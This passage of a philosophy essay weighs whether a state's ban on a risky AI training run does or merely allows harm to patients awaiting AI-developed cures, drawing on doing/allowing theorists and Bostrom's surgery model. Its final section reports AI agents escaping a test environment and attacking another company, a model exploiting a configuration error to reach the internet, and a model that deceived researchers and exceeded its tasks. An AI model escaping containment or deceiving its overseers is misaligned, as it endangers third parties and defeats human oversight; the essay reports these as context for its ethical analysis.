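The surgeon also has a duty to her patient that the scientist does not have to strangers. To see whether this explains the difference, suppose a volunteer is about to leave work to donate bone marrow to a stranger who will die without it. The stranger has no right to her marrow, and she could change her mind. Her employer locks her in the office because he doesn't want to lose a day's work, and the stranger dies. The stranger seems to have a serious complaint against the employer, although he would have had none, or a much weaker one, against the volunteer if she had chosen to stay at work.

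Suppose the scientist is one day from completing a cure that only she can complete, and patients are waiting for it. Forcing her to retire that day looks much like locking up the volunteer. So the scientist in the original example differs from the surgeon mainly because the rescue is more remote and uncertain, not because she owes the patients nothing.

### Whether patients have a claim on the developer's work

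Without a contract, a promise or public funding, patients usually have no right to make a developer finish a treatment. The developer may then generally stop for the year, though any duty it has to help people in need still applies.

Even if the patients have no claim to the developer's treatment, it doesn't follow that the state may block it. A stranger waiting for bone marrow has no right that a volunteer donate, but he may have a right that others not prevent her from donating. Hanser's view allows for this, because he holds that preventing a rescue infringes a negative right. McMahan's rule also doesn't require the victim to have a claim to the aid. The lack of a claim makes a great difference only on Woollard's view, where the state merely allows the deaths unless the developer has already committed the treatment to the patients.

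If the patients' complaint is only against interference, it lasts only as long as the developer is willing to help. Suppose the state bans the run for a year, but the developer would have abandoned it after three months anyway. The ban prevents no rescue in the last nine months. It would be different if another regulator would have imposed the same ban, because the developer would still have been trying to help.

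Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, would ask who has a right to the resource, as he would about the repealed rule. He thinks denying someone a resource is morally different from standard cases of doing or allowing harm, whichever of the two it technically counts as. Ownership matters a great deal when someone takes away a net, a car or a supply of medicine, but it matters little in an ordinary killing, since stabbing someone with your own knife is no better than using a stolen one.

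Hall's argument relies partly on the fact that political societies can distribute resources. Governments tax companies, ration electricity and license drugs, but few people think they may distribute kidneys in the same way. A state therefore has a better claim to control a developer's computers than to control a patient's body, and Hall's view gives the state a defence it would lack if it had killed someone. But the defence works only if the state has legitimate authority over the developer's work. A state that seized the computers without that authority could not excuse itself by saying the patients had never owned them.

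These disagreements affect how large the risk must be to justify a ban. In the invented figures, if the state leaves the developer alone, it allows an accident with an expected toll of 10,000 lives. If it imposes the ban, the expected toll is 10,000 patients. If the ban only allows the patients' deaths, the two options are tied. If the ban does harm, and doing harm needs five times the justification of allowing it, the accident's expected toll would have to exceed 50,000 before the state could impose the ban. If the ban enables harm, and enabling harm needs twice the justification of allowing it, the threshold would be 20,000. Any wrong to the developer would raise these thresholds, and a special duty on the state to prevent the accident would lower them.

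The table assumes that the developer owns the work, has promised it to nobody and would have completed the treatment.

| View | Verdict on the forbidden run | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | The state does harm | The state merely declines to help the developer |
| Bennett | The state does harm, but this has no moral weight in itself | The state merely fails to repeal an old ban |
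| Foot | The state enables harm, which is a way of allowing it | The ban counts as sustaining the disease |
| Rickless | The state enables harm, which is morally equivalent to allowing it | The ban starts a new threat to the patients |
| McMahan | The state does harm, if his rule covers blocking aid | The state provided the resources for the run |
| Woollard | The state allows harm, though by acting | The patients have a claim not based on need, or the developer has committed the treatment to them |
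| Hanser | The state does harm by preventing rescue, which is worse here than letting die | The state owns the resources, which makes the ban no worse than letting die |
| Hall | The state denies the patients a resource | The state has, or lacks, a right to control the resource |
| Barry and Øverland | The state enables harm, which is harder to justify than allowing it and easier than doing it | An unbroken causal process links the ban to the deaths |

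## When a possible future benefit counts as a rescue

Hanser thinks that someone prevents a person from being saved only if the rescue was "actually in the offing", so that the victim would have survived if nothing had got in the way. A rock in the path of Y's car easily meets this condition, because it is already there, it will stop the car, and we know it will save Y. A treatment that might come out of the forbidden run is much further from being a rescue. It may never exist, many people would have to act before it reached a patient, nobody can name the patients it would save, and another laboratory might find it anyway.

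### A one-in-ten chance of a treatment

In the invented example, the model has a 10% chance of yielding a treatment. If the run would have succeeded, a one-year ban prevents the rescue of 100,000 people; otherwise it prevents no rescue. Whoever imposes the ban therefore takes a 10% risk of preventing that rescue, and will probably never learn whether they did. People can count the victims of an accident but can only guess what a forbidden run would have found, so the patients' complaint could be true but is hard to prove.

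In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) extends the doctrine of doing and allowing to uncertain cases like this one. She suggests that our reason against acts that are likely to do harm is stronger than our reason for acts that are just as likely to prevent an equal harm. On this view, a possible harm counts for less when its probability is low.

The table varies the 10% chance and keeps the other invented figures, including the assumption that doing harm needs five times as much justification as allowing it.

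| Chance that the run yields the treatment | Expected deaths from a one-year ban | The same deaths multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 250,000 |

If the state does not impose the ban, it allows an accident with an expected toll of 10,000. A ban that only allows the patients' deaths is therefore justified if the chance of a treatment is below 10%, while a ban that does harm is justified only if the chance is below 2%. The classification matters only between 2% and 10%, because the ban is justified either way below that range and unjustified either way above it.

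In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue against ignoring every outcome below a fixed probability. They imagine a button that brings you a modest benefit but has a chance, just under the cut-off, of killing one person. You are about to press it when you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. You should clearly think again, but a fixed cut-off would still let you press. By the same reasoning, a regulator can't dismiss a 1% chance of curing a common disease, or a developer a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people, just because it is small.

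### The choices between a model and a patient

After a model finds a promising compound, a company has to pay for trials, patients have to volunteer for them, a regulator has to approve the drug, and doctors have to prescribe it. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of happening, the compound would have only about a 41% chance of reaching patients. Critics of a ban therefore overstate the loss if they treat a model's chance of finding a compound as its chance of saving patients.

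Other people's choices might also make the deaths too remote to count as harm that the state did. Quinn suggested that the doctrine should not cover harms that are remote from what we do and that we can trace more directly to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though the dictator would do the killing and would otherwise buy from a competitor. In any case, Quinn's suggestion would do little to excuse a regulator, because the doctors and volunteers needed for a model to benefit a patient do nothing wrong and would help if they had the chance.

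Unruh instead thinks that a harm counts as something we have done only if it follows directly from our action or we could reasonably have foreseen it. In one of her examples, a dog smells someone's shopping and runs across the road, distracting a pedestrian, who drops a cereal bar. A child with a peanut allergy eats the bar and has a severe reaction. This harm is too remote to count as something the shopper did. By this standard, legislators who ban a model after hearing evidence about its treatment can't call the resulting deaths remote, because they could foresee them. They have a better excuse for deaths that a scientist might have prevented 30 years later by building on the model's results.

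### Patients nobody can name

The constraint against doing harm can apply to the legislators even if they don't know who will die. Unruh imagines someone who could tip an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. They can't tell who will drink the water, when, or what the poison will do to them, but the constraint still gives them a reason not to tip it in. The same goes for a state that blocks a treatment for unknown patients. The legislators' case differs from the well case because the run will probably fail, whereas the residue is certain to form.

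A long delay raises a further problem because it affects who the patients are. Small changes to people's lives alter when they conceive children, and so which children they have. Many people born after a ten-year ban would never have existed without it. On one common account, an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, so the ban could not harm these people by delaying their treatment. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that many philosophers reject this account, especially those who believe in constraints against doing harm. The problem hardly arises for a one-year ban, since almost all the patients it affects are already alive.

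### A laboratory abroad

A second regulator who would have imposed the same ban does not excuse the state, just as X still harms Y in Hanser's case if somebody else would otherwise have moved the rock. A laboratory abroad is different because it would replace the rescuer. It is like a second rock further down the slope that stops the car after X moves the first. Y survives, so X has not prevented his rescue. Likewise, if a foreign laboratory supplies the treatment just as early as the banned developer would have done, nobody dies because of the ban. If it supplies the treatment three months later, and the banned run would have succeeded, the ban results in 25,000 deaths instead of 100,000. If the run had a 10% chance of success, the expected number of deaths from the ban falls from 10,000 to 2,500.

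Patients can therefore lose more from a ban that covers more countries. Bostrom discusses a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for a global ban on advanced AI, which would stop the foreign laboratory too. Under a national ban, that laboratory might still develop a treatment for patients, but it might also cause the accident that endangers them.

### How many deaths a delay might cause

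Bostrom writes that if the world forgoes superintelligence, 170,000 people will die every day. This figure covers deaths from all causes, and he does not present it as the number of deaths a day's delay would add. That reading assumes superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Bostrom assumes that it could lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. In a world of 8 billion people, about 15,000 would still die each day, so each day of delay would add about 155,000 deaths, or fewer if the treatments did not reach everyone at once.

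In a debate on an online forum for effective altruists, one participant calculated that pausing AI for a decade would kill about 680 million people. About 63 million people die each year, and the participant expected this to rise to 74 million by 2035. They multiplied an average of 68 million deaths a year by ten and assumed that AI-enabled medicine could have prevented all of these deaths.

The participant compared this toll, about 8.3% of the world's population, with the benefit of a pause that cut the risk of human extinction from 2% to 1%. Such a pause would save about 82 million living people in expectation, far fewer than 680 million. But if AI could have prevented less than about 12% of the deaths, the pause would save more living people than AI would have. The participant's opponent expected a pause to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point a year, but agreed that a pause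 that achieved less would not be worthwhile if future lives counted for nothing.

Accounting for the time clinical trials take would not necessarily lower the estimated total of deaths from a pause. If a ten-year pause delayed every later treatment by ten years, the same number of people would die, but in a later decade. The total would be lower if medicine kept advancing without new AI, or if research caught up after the pause.

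Neither figure is based on treatments that AI has already produced. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. A trial of the drug published in 2025 had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so it could not show how many lives the drug would save. Drugs usually spend years in trials, so approvals in 2025 and 2026 mostly reflect older AI systems and are poor evidence of what superintelligence could do, including whether it could prevent nearly every death. Most of the deaths in these totals therefore don't clearly meet Hanser's condition, since the system that would carry out the rescue does not exist and nobody knows how well it would work. The claim that a pause would "kill" 680 million people goes well beyond what the arithmetic supports.

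### Remote harms and paralysis

Critics of a slowdown might reply that remote and unpredictable deaths should count as harm done too. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that if such deaths count, almost everything we do is wrong.

Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of those drivers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who will grow up to drive, have accidents and perhaps have children. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in 1,000 accidents are fatal. We can therefore expect a single shopping trip to cause many early deaths over the centuries and to prevent many others.

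Most non-consequentialists believe that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. If so, the deaths that a drive to the shops prevents don't cancel out the deaths it causes. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling a pair of magic dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and you get a dollar either way. Most non-consequentialists would say that you must not roll. If driving is like rolling the dice, you shouldn't drive either, and the safest course is to do as little as possible.

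MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and treat it as a problem for the principles that lead to it. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the far future. The argument doesn't help critics of a slowdown in particular, because it implies both that a legislature shouldn't pass a ban and that a developer shouldn't start its computers.

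Unruh's reply depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk in advance. If Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall onto the road, she endangers the drivers below. But if a rock is already there, she might swap it for another that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has done harm, but she had not made anyone more likely to die. Unruh thinks the remote effects of a shopping trip are similar, because for any particular person in the distant future, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), she argues that when an act raises nobody's risk in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

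MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a similar reply and answered it with one of Kamm's cases. A community can buy an ambulance whose on-board AI stops it from braking for a pedestrian when running him over would save more people inside. Everyone might be more likely to survive with this ambulance, but it still seems wrong to use it. A defender of Unruh could answer that the ambulance creates a new risk for pedestrians, even though it lowers their total risk of dying. If that answer is right, a developer can't justify releasing a dangerous model merely by showing that its medical benefits improve everyone's overall chance of survival.

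### Whether a slowdown raises anyone's risk

Suppose a million people have the disease in the invented example. A 10% chance of saving 100,000 of them raises each patient's chance of surviving the year by one percentage point on average. Compared with letting the run continue, the ban therefore raises each patient's risk of dying by one point. Unruh's exception for shopping trips does not cover this effect, because the ban predictably makes things worse for the patients. The exception does cover the ban's unpredictable effects on people born in later centuries, so critics can't add deaths among those people to their case.

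However, the patients' risk rises only in comparison with what would have happened without the ban. The drivers in Unruh's first case were safe from the rock until Ann put it on the rail, whereas the patients were already ill. The ban does not make their disease more dangerous, but they lose a chance of treatment. They lose the same chance when the developer cancels the run, yet the developer seems only to allow their deaths. Raising someone's risk in this comparative sense is therefore not enough to show that the state does harm. Unruh's condition helps to identify when the difference between doing and allowing matters, but we still need a theory such as Quinn's or Woollard's to determine whether the state does or allows harm.

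Going ahead with the run, by contrast, creates a new danger. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying in the accident. A patient might accept that risk for an extra percentage point in their chance of survival, but someone who will never get the disease would face the same risk with no prospect of benefiting from the cure.

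## Stopping a rescue that puts others at risk

Suppose a bystander sees the driver speeding towards the trapped man and shuts a gate across the road. The trapped man lives, but the five people the driver was hurrying to save drown. The bystander has prevented a rescue, and four more people die than if the gate had stayed open. Even so, shutting the gate seems permissible, and few people would call it murder.

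We can change Barnett's operating theatre example in a similar way. Suppose the surgeon is using an anaesthetic gas that is about to leak into the next ward and kill the patients there. Someone who makes her stop because nothing else will protect those patients is not in the gunman's position, even though the patient on the table dies in both cases.

The five drowning people would have a serious complaint against anyone who stopped their rescuer for no good reason. They have a much weaker complaint against the bystander who stopped the driver, because the driver had no right to run someone over to reach them. A state that forbids a training run can defend itself the same way if the developer would be wrong to go ahead. The developer's model might cure many people, but it might also kill people who never agreed to the risk.

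### The conditions for defending others

Most accounts of self-defence also allow a third party to defend the victim, provided the defence is necessary and proportionate and the person it harms is liable. Defence is necessary if no less harmful method would work, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. A person is liable to defensive harm if they have lost their usual right against it, generally because they are responsible for the threat.

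The developer fits the liability condition fairly well, since it knowingly creates the danger. It would also lose only a year's work, which is little compared with 10,000 expected deaths. But the patients didn't create the danger, and they would lose far more than the developer would.

Defenders may sometimes harm people who are not liable, but usually only to prevent a much greater harm. For example, someone protecting a victim may not throw a grenade that kills the attacker and five passers-by. If the patients were like the passers-by, a ban that results in as many deaths as it prevents would be disproportionate. They are more like the drowning people, provided the developer isn't entitled to go ahead. The passers-by were safe until the defender threw the grenade, whereas the drowning people were already in danger and lost only a rescue that the driver was not entitled to carry out.

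Necessity limits how long a ban may last. Suppose three months of safety work would remove 90% of the danger in the invented example. A three-month ban would mean 2,500 expected deaths among the patients and leave an expected accident toll of 1,000. Extending it to a full year to prevent those last 1,000 deaths would mean another 7,500 expected deaths among the patients.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He expects progress to slow after they have solved the easier problems. If he is right, a short pause once the system exists is easier to defend as necessary than a long one that begins years earlier.

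### When the danger is only a probability

The driver was certain to kill the trapped man. Suppose instead that the road is foggy and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is lying on it. The driver may surely go ahead to save five people, and a bystander who shuts the gate does something terrible. Such a small risk of killing someone doesn't make the rescue wrong when it is so likely to save five people.

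The developer's accident is as unlikely as that of the driver in the fog, but it would kill 100 million people, and the run has only a 10% chance of saving anyone. The driver can expect to save 50,000 lives for each one he takes, while the developer can expect to save one for each one taken. The low probability of an accident therefore excuses the developer much less than the driver.

Each person put at risk faces a 1 in 800,000 chance of death, which is about the risk a healthy 20-year-old runs every 16 hours, on Bostrom's figure of 0.07% a year. A ban would lower each patient's chance of survival by one percentage point on average, which is 8,000 times as much. If we compare people's complaints one at a time, before anyone knows what will happen, the patients have by far the strongest.

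But if the accident happens, each of its 100 million victims has lost as much as any patient who dies of the disease, and has the further complaint that the developer killed them. So the verdict depends on which of these two ways we use to compare complaints, even though the expected deaths are the same on both sides. A problem with comparing only the risks beforehand is that a developer could make almost any danger acceptable by spreading it over enough people, because each person's risk would be tiny, however many people were likely to die.

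A low probability of harm also limits what defenders may do. If a man insists on driving with worn tyres, the police may take his keys but may not shoot him. An order to stop training, backed by fines, is like taking the keys. Private violence against a developer's staff would be disproportionate, because it would do severe and nearly certain harm to prevent an unlikely accident, and unnecessary, because there are lawful ways to stop the training.

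### Whether the state should prevent a wrong with good results

Even if the developer would be wrong to go ahead, it doesn't follow that others should stop it. An optimific wrong is a wrong act whose results are at least as good as those of any alternative. Running over the trapped man to save five is an example. Going ahead in the invented example is another, at least in expectation, because it has the same expected toll as delay but does harm instead of allowing it.

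Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, argues that we may let other people commit wrongs that lead to the best outcome. Suppose someone is about to push a hiker off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, which will kill her but save the people further along the track. Most people think this is wrong, and in a large web survey that Mogensen cites, only 11% of participants thought a push of this kind permissible. If you could stop the push but don't, you only allow the hiker's death, and saving the others may be a good enough reason to allow it.

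To support this, Mogensen compares a case in which the hiker is already on the track and you could pull her to safety, but the trolley would then kill the others. He thinks it would be wrong to save her. If you may leave her on the track, you may also let someone push her onto it, unless the wrongness of the push gives you a reason to intervene beyond protecting her. Mogensen admits that he is inclined to think you should stop the push, but he argues that it would be a mistake to value preventing wrong acts in this way.

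His view has some merit. If two strangers are drowning and you can save only one, it would be odd to choose one because she was pushed in and the other slipped. If the wrongness of an act adds nothing to the case for preventing the harm, a state deciding whether to stop the developer should count the accident's victims just as it would count an earthquake's. If letting the run continue would save more people than the accident was expected to kill, the state might then be wrong to stop it.

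Sinclair (2016), in *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, accepts that we do not generally do wrong by failing to prevent a wrong that would produce the best outcome. But he argues that in key cases it is wrong to hold back for the sake of that outcome. One explanation he considers is that someone who lets the hiker fall so that her body will stop the trolley has made her part of their plan. By this standard, a legislature that had no time to consider AI would be in a better moral position than one that studied the danger and decided that the benefits justified the harm to the victims.

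However, this explanation fits the developer less well than it fits the footbridge case. The hiker's body stops the trolley, whereas the accident does nothing to cure the patients, and everyone involved, including a legislature that lets the run continue, would be glad if it never happened. In this respect the developer is more like the driver, who would have preferred a clear road.

In *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*, Lohmar (2025) tries to preserve the intuition that we should intervene. In his example, someone is about to kill a person and use the organs to save five others, and you could prevent it just by letting the killer see you. Lohmar thinks you should, because this is an innocent way to prevent a wrong. But he also thinks we should not prevent a breach of a duty by breaching the same duty ourselves, so you should not kill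 a different innocent person to stop the killer.

Lohmar argues that we can't explain both judgements by adding a duty to prevent immoral acts. He suggests instead that moral duties weaken the reasons in favour of wrong acts. On this view, the five patients' need for organs counts for less as a reason to kill someone. Presumably it also counts for less as a reason to let the killing go ahead, which would explain why you should show yourself.

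Applied to AI, Lohmar's proposal would make the hope of a cure a weaker reason for a wrongful run and a weaker reason against stopping it. But a state may act on this only if a ban is an innocent way to stop the developer. If the ban itself does harm to the patients, the state would breach the duty it wants the developer to respect. So anyone who uses Lohmar's argument to support a ban still has to show that a ban only allows the patients' deaths, or that patients have no complaint about losing a wrongful rescue.

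Patients may also want the developer to do something they believe is wrong. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when their results would be best. The essay *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* distinguishes "quiet" from "robust" deontology, which give rival answers to how we should feel about rights violations that have the best results. A patient can consistently hope that the run will continue while believing it is wrong, but his hope does not entitle him to have the state allow it.

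### The invented example in full

The invented figures show how much these disagreements matter. A year's ban has an expected toll of 10,000 lives among the patients, and going ahead has the same expected toll from an accident. As before, assume that doing harm needs five times the justification of allowing it, and enabling harm needs twice the justification. The developer would do harm by going ahead, so the accident's expected toll counts as 5 × 10,000 = 50,000. Cancelling the run would only allow an expected 10,000 deaths, so the developer should cancel. It could go ahead only if the risk of an accident were at most 1 in 50,000, which would make the expected toll at most 2,000 and its weight at most 10,000.

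Unlike the developer, the state would only be allowing the accident if it stood by, so it gives the accident a weight of 10,000. The weight of the patients' deaths depends on how we classify the ban. The table also gives the risk of an accident above which a ban would be justified. In the last column, the state instead gives the accident the same fivefold weight that the developer must give it for doing harm.

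| What the ban does | Weight of the patients' deaths | Verdict at a risk of 1 in 10,000 | Risk above which a ban is justified | The same, if the accident counts fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows harm | 10,000 | Tie | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Enables harm | 20,000 | Stand by | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Does harm | 50,000 | Stand by | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a ban does harm and the accident gets no extra weight, then at any risk between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,000 the developer ought to stop but the state may not make it stop. The highest risk in this range is 25 times the lowest. Even if the ban only allows harm, there is still a narrower range, between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000.

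If the accident counts five times as much for the state too, and the ban only allows harm, the state may step in as soon as the developer ought to stop. At the original risk of 1 in 10,000, a ban is justified if it allows or enables harm, and the two options tie if it does harm. This fivefold weight is the sort of extra reason to prevent wrongs that Mogensen rejects.

The gate case is a problem for Mogensen. If the bystander shuts the gate, one person is saved and five drown. If only the number of lives matters, shutting it is unjustified even if the bystander merely allows the five to drown. Anyone who thinks the bystander may shut it must therefore give extra weight to preventing the driver's wrong, or less weight to a rescue that depends on that wrong. Mogensen can consistently reply that the bystander should leave the gate open, but many people will find that harder to accept than the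 claim that there is extra reason to prevent wrongdoing.

### Risky surgery and Russian roulette

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because it suggests we would be safe if we declined to play. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease, whose risk of dying on any given day is small but adds up. A bypass operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health.

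His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

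(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the figure of 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years to live instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below about 33% (1 − 40/60).

Bostrom writes that the analysis behind the 97% figure "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Even if launching immediately is better than never launching, waiting a few years may be better than either. His later models allow for delay, safety research and aversion to risk, and many of them support a short pause before full deployment. He also lists ways a real pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret programmes or lasting much longer than intended.

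### One operation on everyone

A heart patient can decide for himself whether surgery is worth the risk, but an AI launch would impose its risk on everyone at once. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, since the old and seriously ill have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy. Suppose a successful launch would leave everyone with 60 years to live and a failed one would kill everyone. Someone with 10 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 83%, while someone with 50 years left would gain only if the risk were below 17%. At a risk of 50%, the launch would raise the first person's life expectancy to 30 years and reduce the second's to the same figure. The first person's gain would not justify imposing that risk on the second, just as a surgeon may not operate on one patient because the operation would be good for another.

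Consent is also more than evidence of a patient's interests. If a competent patient refuses an operation that would probably lengthen his life, a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs him. Bostrom's model can show that a launch would raise average life expectancy, but that doesn't give the developer permission to endanger any particular person. In the example of the leaking gas, the patient on the table may accept the danger for himself but not for the people in the next ward, even if some of them need the same operation.

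In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent central to his criticism of Bostrom, whose paper doesn't mention it. He thinks the omission suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He grants that asking every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but says that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

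A majority vote would not be consent in the surgeon's sense, because if 60% of 8 billion people voted for a launch, the other 3.2 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. The vote would give something more like the authority a government has to build a road, knowing that some people will die on it. That authority may be enough when the risks are small and the benefits widely shared. Requiring unanimous consent would rule out ordinary driving as well as AI, since drivers don't ask every pedestrian's permission. But the greater the danger, the less plausible it is that a majority may accept it on everyone's behalf.

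Critics of a ban can reply that the patients never consented to the delay. The strength of this reply depends on whether the ban does harm or only allows it. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to decline to operate. Likewise, a developer doesn't need the patients' permission to cancel its own run. To go ahead, it would need the permission of the people it would endanger, or some substitute for that permission. If a ban harms the patients, the state also needs a substitute for their permission, and it would have to appeal to its political authority, just as the developer might.

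Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers only people now alive and mostly measures the length and quality of their lives. Häggström cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is a reasonable challenge to a model in which death at 40 and death at 1,000 differ mainly in the quantity of life lived.

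Bostrom's paper says that it leaves out future generations and that other work would have to consider them. Häggström anticipates this defence and is not satisfied by it, because he thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they choose to publish on first. When other readers made similar complaints online, Bostrom argued that governments usually take an even narrower view than his, giving little weight to people in other countries as well as to people in the distant future. He is probably right about governments, but this doesn't show that they are entitled to gamble with those people's lives.

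One of these readers pointed out that the simplest model would also approve of killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the outcomes were equally good. This reply draws on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which his model leaves out. The distinction may help justify a government's decision to let developers carry on, but it doesn't help justify a developer's decision to launch, because the developer is acting rather than merely allowing the launch.

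Bostrom and Häggström agree that the model's conclusions depend heavily on how dangerous AI is. Bostrom gives results for a version that allows for risk aversion. If safety research reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best choice in this version is to launch at once when the initial risk is 5%, wait about a year when it is 20%, and wait more than eight years when it is 50%. If safety research achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch at once when the risk is 50% and never to launch when it is 80%.

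The size of the risk can also settle the invented example, whether a ban does harm or only allows it. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the accident's expected toll is 100,000, and a ban is justified even if it does harm and the accident gets no extra weight. At 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 1,000, so the developer may go ahead and the state must not stop it, even if a ban would only allow the patients to die.

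## Developers who hold back and states that forbid

A developer that cancels its own training run and a state that forbids the run are at opposite ends of a scale. In between, several developers may agree to stop, a supplier may refuse to sell them chips, or a state may let them continue only under certain conditions. These cases differ in who owns the resources that the patients go without, whether anyone who wants to continue has to stop, and whether anyone uses force.

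| Who restrains whom | Whose resources the patients go without | Does anyone who wants to carry on have to stop? | Does anyone use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer stops | Its own | No | No |
| Several developers agree to stop | Their own | Only if one of them would rather carry on | Only if courts enforce the agreement |
| A supplier refuses chips or access | The supplier's | Yes, unless the developer can buy elsewhere | No |
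| A state attaches conditions | The developer's | For as long as it takes to meet them | Against developers that ignore them |
| A state bans the work | The developer's | Yes | Yes |

These features don't always change together. A supplier can stop a developer without force, and a state that threatens heavy fines may stop nobody if every developer already meets its conditions.

### One developer stops

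In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it responded by stopping reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and admitted that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

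In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It also dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

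Both pauses and the cancelled release were self-restraint by OpenAI. The US government was hardly forcing it to stop, since President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the cancelled run because OpenAI had already trained it. But OpenAI would have had to do further work to release it and then keep running it for users, so shelving it still looks like withholding aid. Users also kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

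OpenAI's August pause did not stop its competitors. A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic then paused its own higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

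Nobody knows whether any of these pauses delayed a treatment. In the invented example, delaying the run by a year leads to 10,000 expected deaths. If OpenAI's work had been as valuable to patients as that run, the 11-day pause would have led to about 300 expected deaths.

### What a developer owns

A developer that pauses can say it is only withholding what it owns. Public funding might weaken this defence, and Barnett's opponent made an exception for research that public money has already paid for. Suppose a government paid for 40% of the cancelled run on condition that the developer publish its results. The public can then demand the results that exist, but this condition doesn't oblige the developer to produce more. If the grant did require the developer to finish, stopping would break the agreement, though the government could release it from that obligation. Patients would have a stronger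 claim of their own if the government had bought the treatment on their behalf.

Developers also train their models on text, images and records that other people made. If a man builds a boat from timber he took from his neighbours' woods without asking, they can demand payment, or perhaps their timber back. It is less clear that they can demand he sail out to rescue any of them who is drowning, although he may have a duty to do so anyway. Similarly, people whose work went into a model may be entitled to payment or to have their work removed, without being entitled to a cure. They would also disagree about what to do with the model, since some would want the developer to stop.

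The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that in August 2026 the EU's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not done so, partly so that copyright holders could find out whether the companies had used their work. Copyright can help an author stop a company from using a book, but it doesn't give the author a right to make the company continue training. Patients whose medical records trained a model have a better case for making the company continue if they provided the records in return for access to any resulting treatment.

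Such a promise makes stopping harder to justify, but most users have not received one. A ChatGPT subscriber has a claim to the service they bought, and perhaps to notice before it ends. A plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October did not give subscribers a right to it. A hospital that had signed a contract for the model and cancelled its older software would have a much stronger complaint.

The defence is weakest when the developer is the only possible source of the treatment. Being the only person who can help gives someone a stronger reason to help, though it doesn't turn letting someone die into killing. How the developer became the only source may matter more. A company may have no competitors because nobody else has worked out how to make the treatment, or because it holds the patents and sues anyone who tries.

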